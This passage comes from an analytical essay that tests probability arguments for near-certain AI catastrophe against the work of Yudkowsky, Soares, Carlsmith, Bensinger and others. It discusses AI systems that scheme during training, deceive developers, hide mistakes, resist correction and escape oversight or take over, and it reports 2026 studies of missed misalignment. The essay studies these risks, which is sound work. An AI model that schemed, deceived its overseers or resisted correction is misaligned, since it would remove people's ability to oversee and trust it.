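Pessimists may also argue that the engineers are the ones who need a reliable theory, because a superintelligence has to work safely the first time, and that they don't have one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that readers can at least see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". They are right, and nothing in the history of physics helps an optimist who puts catastrophe at 0.01 percent answer them. But a moderate could agree and put catastrophe at 30 percent. Suppose someone is 97 percent sure that a misaligned superintelligence would win, and thinks evolution and the lack of theory make misalignment 70 percent likely. Her conditional estimate of catastrophe is 68 percent. To get above 90, she would need to be at least 93 percent sure of misalignment,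 and the evidence from evolution is too weak to justify that.

### Which predictions people remember

Three successes and three failures don't show that theory is right half the time. People remember Neptune because the prediction was impressive, and Vulcan because Einstein explained why it wasn't there, but they forget most of the others. Few people have heard that before the Mike test in 1952, scientists also considered whether the explosion might cause a tsunami by starting an underwater landslide, or cool the whole planet by filling the upper atmosphere with dust. Kunkle and Ristvet report that experts advised precautions against a landslide but thought it too unlikely to require major changes to the plan, and that two studies found no appreciable chance of a change in climate. Neither disaster happened.

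Some famous predictions succeeded by luck. Percival Lowell used small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict a ninth planet about seven times as heavy as the Earth. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto roughly 6 degrees from one of Lowell's predicted positions. But Pluto has about 0.2 percent of the Earth's mass, far too little to have caused the irregularities, which came from errors in the data. And as with the colliders, if a confident assurance of safety had ended with everyone dead, nobody would be left to record the failure.

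The four conditions have a similar weakness, because they come from cases whose outcomes we already know. In 1859 most astronomers would have said that Newton's law had passed every test in circumstances like Mercury's. Anyone who applies the conditions to AI has to decide which circumstances count as similar before knowing the outcome.

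## Do many separate routes to failure add up to near-certainty?

You can be 93 percent sure that something will go wrong without being that sure about any one thing. If a journey has five connections and you have an 80 percent chance of making each, you have only a 33 percent chance of making them all. Soares argued in his 2022 post that humanity is in this position. People kept telling him that disaster would take a long chain of unlikely events, and he replied that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

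An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several events is enough to cause it, and conjunctive if it requires all of them. On a trip with several connections, arriving late is disjunctive because missing one connection is enough, and arriving on time is conjunctive because you have to make them all. The opposite of a disjunctive outcome is always conjunctive, so "there are many routes to catastrophe" and "survival needs many things to go right" can be the same claim.

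### What Soares thinks has to go right

Some of Soares's requirements concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to prevent anyone from destroying the world. A leading organization must know about it, accept it, and have enough time to build and align the system. He thinks this very likely requires either one organization to be several years ahead or all the leaders to be careful and avoid putting pressure on each other. Governments must also avoid mistakes that would stop this plan.

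The technical work has to succeed too. Alignment researchers need a central role in building the AGI. They have to do much of their work before there is an AGI to study, and notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The first teams to reach AGI must also care about alignment in a sensible way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, and avoid splitting up or leaking what they know.

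The list has about fifteen items. If they were independent, someone could give each an 86 percent chance of turning out well and still put survival at about 10 percent. If the three broad groups were independent, survival would fall below 10 percent once each group had less than about a 46 percent chance.

Soares calls the list a toy model and admits that some items can replace others. Excellent technical work might make up for a badly run organization. Such substitutes can make survival much more likely. If two independent conditions each have a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival is 25 percent when both are needed and 75 percent when either is enough.

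Some items also cover the same danger. Soares wants the leading team to keep its insights secret because a longer lead might give it three years for alignment instead of six months. But "enough time" is already on the list, so multiplying both probabilities counts part of that risk twice.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arranged the argument the other way round, so that catastrophe requires every step. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. All his premises are about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

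| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
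| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent. A small change in each premise can have that effect, since six premises at 61 percent each give 5 percent and six at 68 percent give 10. To get above 90 percent, the six would have to average more than 98 percent. If Carlsmith became certain of both premises he put at 40 percent and changed nothing else, his total would be only 32 percent.

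Yudkowsky thinks that arguments of this form tend to make events look less likely than they are, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities. The result will be too low if she forgets to assume at each stage that the earlier ones have happened, since their happening often makes the next one more likely. It will also be too low if she is reluctant to write down a figure like 98 percent, or if the event could happen without going through all of her stages.

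In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and multiplied the chances together. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be better than even.

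Carlsmith guards against part of this by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises, and he added an appendix on the hazards of arguments with many steps. But conditional probabilities help only if the person estimating them really imagines that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith also presents his argument as only one version of the worry about AI, so he deliberately leaves other routes to catastrophe out of his total.

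A list like Soares's can lead to the same mistakes in the opposite direction. The table shows the result of giving each of six steps the same probability, conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Probability given to each step | Catastrophe, if it needs all six steps | Catastrophe, if survival needs all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
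| 95% | 74% | 26% |
| 98% | 89% | 11% |

A cautious person who avoids probabilities above 80 percent will conclude that catastrophe is unlikely if she starts from a list like Carlsmith's and likely if she starts from one like Soares's. She may feel equally reasonable both times. Moderate answers to enough questions will always produce an extreme result, so such a result from either kind of list is weak evidence until somebody has checked the individual figures.

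### One cause behind many failures

Suppose survival requires five things, each with a 60 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then about 92 percent, which is the near-certainty the pessimist claims.

But the five may all depend on how competently humanity deals with AI. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a competent world, in which each requirement succeeds 95 percent of the time. In the other 70 percent, each succeeds 45 percent of the time. Taken alone, each requirement has the same chance as before:

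0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.60

The chance that all five succeed is now:

0.30 × 0.95⁵ + 0.70 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.245

The chance of survival has risen from 8 percent to about 25 percent, and the chance of catastrophe has fallen from 92 percent to about 75 percent, even though no single requirement has become more likely to be met. About 95 percent of the chance of survival comes from the competent world.

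This is because each success is evidence about which world we are in. After the first requirement succeeds, the probability of a competent world rises from 30 percent to 48, and the second requirement's chance of success rises from 60 percent to 69. After four have succeeded, the fifth has a 90 percent chance. Someone who multiplies five 60 percent chances together ignores these increases. Yudkowsky warns about the same error, which here overstates the probability of catastrophe.

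| Number of requirements | Survival if they are independent | Survival in the two-world example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 32% |
| 5 | 8% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 11% |

Soares anticipates this objection in his post, where he imagines a reader accusing him of the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agrees that his requirements are correlated and accepts that a longer list can't push the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. In the table, the probability of survival keeps falling slowly because even the competent world sometimes fails. If the competent world never failed, survival would stay above 30 percent however many requirements he added.

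He replies that the competent world is very unlikely because "the world is derpy", meaning clumsy and foolish. His main evidence is the early American response to COVID, when, as he describes it, the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He therefore calls it wishful thinking to expect an AI accident to make people act sensibly. He also suspects many people are hopeful only about the part of the problem they know least. Technical people can see that the technical work is going badly but assume that policymakers have things under control, and policymakers assume the reverse.

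The pandemic also gives moderates some evidence, since people were receiving effective vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus. The most technical task went best, and its success made up for a good deal of failure elsewhere. But this helps moderates less than it seems to, because it also suggests that humanity can be very good at one task and bad at another during the same crisis. If competence is that uneven, Soares's requirements are less correlated, and a long list of them is harder to complete.

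Once the requirements are correlated, the number of routes to failure matters much less than the probability of the competent world. In the example with five requirements, catastrophe is more than 90 percent likely only if the competent world has less than about an 11 percent chance. Soares also allows for his model being wrong, and any chance of survival in that case counts toward the same 10 percent total. If he thought the model had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and survival a 70 percent chance in that case, the competent world could have only about a 7 percent chance.

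Soares himself says his whole argument could fail if he is wrong about one variable, humanity's competence. People would have to rapidly become much better at handling AGI than they seem to be at everything else. His evidence for incompetence comes mostly from one country's mistakes in one crisis and from his low opinion of current alignment research. That could justify thinking a competent response is less likely than not, but to justify a figure as low as 7 percent, he would need a broader record of how governments and companies have dealt with dangerous technologies, including the cases that went well.

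### When is a failure fatal?

A missed requirement causes a catastrophe only if nothing afterwards prevents it. This is why titotal objected that Soares had not listed the AI's victory over humanity as a premise. Without that premise, the argument gives only the chance that something goes wrong, which we still have to multiply by the chance that the failure is fatal. In the example with five correlated requirements, something goes wrong about 75 percent of the time. If 80 percent of those failures are fatal, the chance of catastrophe is about 60 percent. To put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent, even someone who is 97 percent sure that a requirement will fail has to think that more than about 93 percent of such failures would be fatal.

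titotal also complained that Soares treats the alignment problem and existential risk as the same thing. An AI might do things that nobody wants without causing human extinction. A company could discover after release that its system cheats, hides mistakes or resists correction, and could then lose a great deal of money and replace it.

Rob Bensinger's defense of the missing premise rests on how limited human minds are. Besides the comparison with Go, he points out that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. He imagines an AI that holds a hundred complex mathematical structures in its working memory at once and sees the connections between them. He argues that people with calculators can't do the same, because much gets lost when the work is spread over separate brains and machines. This makes it plausible that such an AI would make discoveries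 that people would miss. But Bensinger counts as "early" any AGI built within five years of the first system that could do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science. Five years is long enough for people to have other powerful AI systems helping them, and a comparison between one AI and one human brain leaves those out.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They begin with an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. A survival story is a type of future in which one of these premises is false. They describe four such stories and see serious difficulties with each.

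- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The difficulty is that AI can help improve AI, and that millions of systems no smarter than humans could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, and every company or country would be tempted to continue. The three philosophers think an accident that AI had clearly caused could bring about a ban.
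- In alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. Indifference would be enough. But if an indifferent AI simply left the Earth, its makers would go back to work and build one they could use.
- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and new abilities may appear before anyone knows how to control them.

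They consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes oversight look especially hard. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 5 percent over 50 years but 86 percent over 2,000. Someone could therefore be nearly certain of catastrophe over that period and still think everyone alive today will probably be fine. Soares's claim is much stronger because it is about our lifetimes.

Cappelen and colleagues also define destruction more narrowly than this report defines AI catastrophe. Their definition covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI permanently holds political power while letting people live as they like.

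They compare their four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes. Catastrophe happens only if it gets through all four, so its probability is the product of four chances of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier stories have already failed. They work out the total for several imaginary people:

| Chance that each story succeeds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
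|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6% | 22% | 48% | 66% |

The person they call a pessimist expects every story to fail nine times in ten and still reaches only 66 percent. For someone who gives each story between 5 and 25 percent, the total runs from about 32 to 81 percent. (The paper prints 24 percent for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

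To put catastrophe at 90 percent, a person has to give each of the four stories about a 97 percent chance of failing, because 0.974⁴ is about 0.90. If she gives one story a better chance of success, she has to give the others less, and if one has a 10 percent chance, the other three must be certain to fail. A pessimist who makes only the conditional claim about superintelligence can ignore both plateaus, but she still has to give alignment and oversight each about a 95 percent chance of failing.

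Correlation between the stories' failures now raises the risk. Suppose each story fails half the time overall. If the failures are independent, all four stories fail about 6 percent of the time. But suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each story independently fails 90 percent of the time if it is hard and 10 percent if it is easy. Then all four fail about 33 percent of the time. The formula allows for this, but the person using it has to lower her estimate of the chance that oversight works once she has assumed that the AI is misaligned and that humanity failed to ban it. Cappelen and colleagues call the difficulties with their stories structurally independent, though they later admit that a conflict between AI and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder.

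The paper concludes that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", which is far from near-certainty. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance, then extremely powerful AI has at least a 20 percent chance. An optimist who puts the total risk below 5 percent must then think that alignment or oversight would save humanity in more than 75 percent of those cases.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that the three philosophers haven't shown that alignment is in much trouble. They expect companies to build AI workers that promote one group's interests against another's. Svarc replies that countries also promote one group's interests against another's, but without an account of how and why, nobody would conclude from this that countries will destroy humanity. He accepts that AI systems with very different goals might all want some power, but says this doesn't settle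 how much they would want or what they would give up for it. A father, for example, wants money and influence to look after his children, but he doesn't want as much as possible regardless of what he must give up.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, which may not be true of humans and a superintelligence. But they say they never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely. Their argument needs only that the pursuit of power "shaves a few percentage points off" alignment's chance of success. A pessimist needs much more, because she has to bring that chance down to a few percent.

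### Bounds from opposite ends

Leonard Dung accepts the method but doubts that the list of survival stories is complete. Any story the three philosophers missed would lower the risk, so he treats their calculation as an upper bound. A list of routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound, because any missed route would raise the risk. Dung proposes using both. If the lower bound comes out higher than the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong, so comparing them helps check figures that nobody can test directly.

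Dung's example of a neglected story is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them may be misaligned and outside anyone's control, but none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to why no human has caused an existential catastrophe. No single person is able to, and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate. He also doesn't think it helps to add a fifth story called "any other way of surviving", because that makes the list logically complete without solving the catch-all problem.

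If he is right, a list of survival stories can't prove near-certainty, however unlikely the stories are. Suppose each of the four has only a 2 percent chance. The probability that all four fail is then about 92 percent, and unlisted stories with a joint chance of 3 percent would bring the probability of catastrophe below 90 percent. An upper bound also can't show that the risk is at least 5 percent, though Cappelen and colleagues used it that way.

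Such figures are bounds only if the probabilities that go into them are right, so calling them bounds can mislead. If alignment has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and an optimist estimates 50 percent, her "upper bound" may be far below the true risk.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes disasters that somebody triggers all at once, such as a nuclear war, from those that build up gradually, such as a financial crisis. Banks can grow more fragile for years without visible trouble, until one shock brings many of them down. In the same way, widespread use of fairly ordinary AI might slowly weaken governments, economies and armies that depend on each other. A technical plateau would not prevent this, so catastrophe could happen even if one of the survival stories seemed to have come true.

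Cappelen and colleagues answer that such a future wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because AI that can destroy humanity over hundreds of years is powerful enough by their definition. This fixes the formula but makes a technical plateau less likely. Someone who gave it a 30 percent chance because she doubts that superintelligence is possible now has to consider whether much weaker systems could also destroy humanity, so her 30 percent may be too high.

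They accept Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, and they are happy to add a world of many AI systems as a fifth survival story. If each story has a 10 percent chance of coming true, adding the fifth lowers the probability of catastrophe from 66 percent to 59. For that probability to reach 90 percent, each of the five would need about a 98 percent chance of failing. They aren't sure whether a world of many systems would be safer than one with a single superintelligence. Suppose 40 percent of superintelligent systems are aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 40 percent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, humanity might survive with about 40 percent of the resources. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity despite the others, and aligned systems might be less capable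 because alignment has drawbacks.

They don't think they have missed much else. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons she might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. She could have a reason you haven't thought of, they say, but it would be strange if that was what kept her away. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligence. Even the mechanics, who knew cars well, gave too little weight to causes missing from the fault tree.

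Estimating from both ends would also help with the other bias in those experiments, people's tendency to give more probability to whatever someone has spelled out for them. To establish near-certainty this way, a pessimist needs routes to catastrophe whose probabilities add up to a lower bound above 90 percent after she removes the overlap between them. Carlsmith's route contributes a little over 10 percentage points by 2070. Later decades and other routes, such as deliberate misuse, would add some more. Most of the rest would have to come from giving his own premises much higher probabilities, including the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, to which he gave 40 percent.

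## Does the default difficulty of alignment justify near-certainty?

Pessimists think Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise is far too low. They think an AI will end up with the wrong goals unless engineers do something specific to prevent it, and that nobody yet knows what to do. Nobody needs a special reason to expect bricks tipped off a lorry to land in a heap instead of forming a house. Pessimists think the same is true of expecting a bad outcome from superintelligence, so anyone who predicts a good one has to explain how people will bring it about.

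Yudkowsky's best-known case for this view is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of difficulties that he first posted in June 2022. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, where each unit applies a function to its input and passes on the result. For decades, most researchers used a complicated S-shaped function that made networks with many layers hard to train. Then they found that max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better.

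He also sets a low standard, since he would accept an AI that could do some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that almost all the difficulty is in making extinction less than certain, and that reducing the risk below 5 percent would then probably take only slightly more effort.

If he is right about that, the overall probability of catastrophe depends mostly on how likely researchers are to find the missing ideas in time. If catastrophe is certain without those ideas and 5 percent likely with them, the chance of finding them must be below about 10.5 percent for the overall probability to exceed 90 percent. It took decades to find max(x, 0), which is a reason to think the chance is low. But it is hard to estimate how long an idea will take to find without knowing what it is.

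Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one chance. He calls an attempt to align an AI critical if the AI could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Engineers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a critical attempt that kills them.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the earlier learning may not be enough. Engineers usually correct an AI by letting it act and adjusting it when the result is bad, which they can't do with actions that would kill them. They therefore have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also not appear until late. For instance, an AI can't deceive its programmers until it is clever enough. Yudkowsky guesses that if deception appears at about the average point, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after deception does.

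Engineers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. But Yudkowsky points out that they would have to foresee all the important ones, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on a much more capable system. He also expects AI's abilities to grow quickly at some point, which could break several safeguards at once.

As Kraus objected, this assumes a sudden jump from systems too weak to reveal the real problems to systems strong enough to kill everyone. If a misaligned AI can do serious damage and still lose, engineers get more attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail drops from 90 percent with one attempt to 59 percent with five independent ones. Extra attempts help less if they tend to fail for the same reason, but engineers would also learn from each failure.

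A first attempt can succeed, as it did with the uranium bomb. Yudkowsky would answer that the bomb's designers understood the physics, while AI researchers have no such understanding. He may be right, but then failure is likely because researchers lack that understanding, and having only one chance makes the failure fatal.

### Bensinger's ten premises

Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023) gives a shorter version of the case. It concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people can. The table summarizes each of his premises and gives a doubt that could keep a moderate from assigning it a probability of 90 percent or more.

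| Premise | Possible doubt |
|---|---|
| Such AI will very soon far outperform humans | "Soon" could still leave years in which weaker AI helps |
| Most plans that achieve something extremely hard would kill everyone | Nobody picks plans at random |
| Today's methods produce something closer to a random plan than to a plan by brilliant humans | Something can be closer to random and still far from it |
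| Humans are safe because of complicated machinery in the brain, which AI lacks | AI could be safe for other reasons |
| Such AI is probably less than 50 years away | Progress could stall |
| Nobody knows how to align it, and ten years of work have hardly helped | Newer results look better |
| Complex new software usually goes wrong | Programmers usually get to fix it |
| As of April 2023, the world isn't taking the danger seriously | Governments and companies have since done more |
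| Engineers can train AI only on rough stand-ins for what they want | The stand-ins may be good enough |
| Nobody can do things a safe developer should be able to do, such as checking what an AI is thinking about | Cruder checks may be enough |

Bensinger notes that catastrophe can be likely even if some of his premises are false, so it would be unfair to multiply ten probabilities. He calls the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and he doesn't expect readers to become as confident as he is from a short overview. He also says he would be optimistic if he learned such AI was 200 years away, so his pessimism depends partly on when he expects it to arrive.

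The two premises about plans are the most important, because they concern what the AI would do. Bensinger imagines picking at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely hard technical goal, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone. A plan is more likely to succeed if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing anyone who might interfere. Humans might interfere, and they use food, air and sunlight that could be used for the plan.

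He applies his claim about random plans to AI by saying that today's methods are on track to produce something more like a random plan than like the plans of a civilization of geniuses. In a footnote, he concedes that neither is a particularly good approximation. AI systems could be more like random plans than like the geniuses' plans and still differ greatly from both. So even if he is right about random plans, near-certainty about them doesn't carry over to AI systems that are only somewhat similar.

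### Can ignorance favor catastrophe?

Bensinger's post also quotes a conversation in which Aryeh Englander asks Yudkowsky how anyone can be so sure. Yudkowsky answers that the less you trust arguments about the future, the more you should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no random arrangement contains humans. He is in effect claiming that the probability of catastrophe is close to 100 percent even if we set his argument aside. If that is right, doubt about his argument would hardly lower his estimate.

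He is right that ignorance doesn't make the chances 50-50, but the same reasoning would have failed badly in the past. In 1900 nobody could have predicted the state of the solar system in 2000, and almost no random arrangement of its atoms contains humans, or even the Earth. Expecting both to be gone by then would still have been foolish, because things tend to stay roughly as they are unless something changes them.

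A pessimist can reply that a superintelligence would change them. That is sensible, but it assumes that the AI will rearrange the solar system, and for purposes that have nothing to do with us. Anyone who doubts those claims has no reason to expect a random arrangement. Yudkowsky himself calls the argument an "intuition pump" and not a fully valid argument.

Englander objects that uncertainty about how a rocket will perform is different from uncertainty about whether AI is like a rocket at all. He grants that the first may not lower Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk, but he thinks the second should, because many of the other ways of thinking about AI imply less risk. Yudkowsky replies that people trying to build the first flying machine can't make it fly by recruiting more and more optimists with different theories. He adds that even the most doomed world would contain plenty of people who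 deny that it is doomed.

So the existence of optimists is weak evidence, though disagreement from well-informed people is still some evidence. And somebody did eventually build a flying machine, after many failed attempts. Pessimists would say that we couldn't recover from a failed attempt with superintelligence, so their argument again depends on the claim that there is only one chance.

### Counting possible goals

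Other pessimists count the possible goals of an AI, not the possible arrangements of the solar system. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a version of this argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming. An AI schemes if it behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own goals later. According to this argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well for now would help with nearly all of them. The conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, since there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

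Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the network saw only 992 of them. The number of ways to answer the rest has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly every sum wrong. Someone who counted the possibilities would expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else. But such networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

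Other researchers found some of these bad networks by rewarding failure on new examples. The networks were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others, and many were close to the networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training still doesn't produce them, so it doesn't select at random from all the networks that fit the training examples.

A count gives a probability only if you know how much weight each possibility should get. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a random straight line is drawn from one point on the circle to another, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

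- If you choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. A "random goal" is also undefined until someone specifies how to choose it, and for AI the method of choosing is training.

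Several defenders of counting, including Evan Hubinger, give a good reply to the addition example in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay. They argue that we should count the ways of building a network, not the ways it could behave. A network can follow a simple rule such as addition whatever values many of its parameters take, so a huge number of networks follow that rule. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. It may still predict bad goals, since the simplest goal that does well in training may not be the one engineers wanted.

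One commenter adds that training can't rule out a capable schemer, because it gives the right answers whatever its goal is. A bad method of adding, by contrast, is ruled out when it gives wrong answers to the training problems. The commenter accepts that this argument works only if the AI is already able to scheme, and that counting otherwise provides negligible evidence.

Another commenter mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. As a pessimist would expect, the AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. But when the researchers moved the coin to random places in about 2 percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though it could have learned countless other strange rules from those few games.

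Some defenders of counting arguments say that almost any reasonable way of weighting goals makes friendly ones rare. *Counting arguments in AI safety* responds that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal smarter than a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. Nobody knows whether training can be made to favor "don't kill us" as strongly as evolution favors legs.

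One commenter who takes the counting argument seriously starts from practically no chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly. Using numbers made up on the spot, the commenter raises this to around 20 percent because the network learns from human text, and to perhaps 50 percent after later training. Almost all of the final estimate therefore comes from beliefs about training rather than from the initial count.

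Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming only returns us to the probability we would assign without that argument. They also have some evidence that training favors systems that behave as people want, since AI would otherwise be commercially useless. But that evidence comes mostly from tasks where people can check the results, and an estimate as low as 0.1 percent needs much stronger support.

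### Will people's efforts fail?

Even if an AI would almost certainly have bad goals by default, people are trying to prevent that. A bridge collapses by default if nobody calculates the loads, yet most bridges stand. Bensinger grants a similar point about NASA, whose rockets usually work although many things have to go right. A default becomes a forecast only when we add how likely the efforts are to fail:

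P(catastrophe) = P(bad goals without effort) × P(effort fails) × P(failure is fatal)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If AI is 99 percent likely to have bad goals when no one tries to prevent them, and 97 percent of failures to prevent them are fatal, then efforts at prevention have to fail about 94 percent of the time for the overall probability of catastrophe to reach 90 percent. If those efforts succeed a quarter of the time, the overall probability is about 72 percent.

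Yudkowsky's evidence that alignment efforts will fail is mostly about the people involved. In *AGI Ruin* he says that safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that AI developers take less care than engineers building an ordinary bridge. Bensinger cites Soares, who thinks alignment is difficult mainly because of his experience working on it. These are serious criticisms from people who know the field, but they describe it as it was several years ago.

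### Evidence from 2026

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. It worked on problems such as flattery, political bias and some tricks for getting around a model's rules.

In a larger study reported in August, Anthropic gave its model Claude ten kinds of alignment failure to correct in other models. Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had worked with. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

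This is evidence against Bensinger's claim that alignment research is hardly progressing, and against the idea that fixes will break as soon as a model grows. But Anthropic chose failures that it already knew how to measure, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models can be made safe. The step to superintelligence may also be far bigger than the 4.7-fold increase in model size tested.

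Suppose a pessimist thinks such a result was half as likely if catastrophe is coming as it was if humanity will survive. The result should then halve her odds of catastrophe, which lowers an estimate of 97 percent only to 94, and one of 91 percent to about 83. Further independent results like this would bring even the higher estimate below 90.

In September, after investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It couldn't find a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning, one of the problems it was investigating, had become less common in its newer models. It has since added tests aimed directly at the bad behavior.

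Anthropic could add those tests because the failure left it free to try again. Yudkowsky worries about the first system whose failure would not leave developers free to try again. If developers miss serious misalignment in systems they can study for as long as they like, they may well miss it in one that is trying to hide it. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a model that behaves well alone may be less safe as part of a group.

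### What it costs to say that the results won't carry over

Pessimists can still reply that success with today's systems may not carry over to superintelligence. Anthropic partly agrees, since its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats what to do once models become smarter than people as a separate question from whether alignment research can keep up.

But a pessimist who says that results on weaker systems don't matter has to ignore the bad results as well. If Anthropic's findings in August can't lower her estimate, its missed warnings in September can't raise it. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. If a theory makes no predictions about today's AI, evidence from today's AI can neither refute nor support it.

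She could say that failure is stronger evidence than success. A student who can't do arithmetic will certainly fail calculus, while one who can may still fail. This is reasonable, but success must still be some evidence that alignment will work later. Suppose that before seeing any results, she gives alignment a 5 percent chance of working on a superintelligence and a 50 percent chance of working on today's models. If failure today would mean certain failure later, then success today has to raise the later chance to 10 percent for the two cases to average 5, so her estimate of failure drops from 95 percent to 90.

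Yudkowsky makes some predictions that people could test before anyone builds a superintelligence. He expects problems suppressed by a first fix to return in more capable systems, and several safeguards to fail at about the same time. If Anthropic's ten fixes all stopped working on a somewhat larger model, that would be strong evidence for his view. A pessimist who correctly predicted how much larger the model would have to be could gain a lot of credibility.

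Until then, she needs to be very confident that the good results won't carry over. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if they do and 97 percent if they don't. To stay at 90 percent overall, she has to be about 88 percent sure that they won't carry over. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting new problems at higher levels of ability make that outcome possible, and perhaps likely, but he has no measurements that would support a figure as high as 88 percent.

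## Does strong optimization turn small alignment flaws into near-certain failure?

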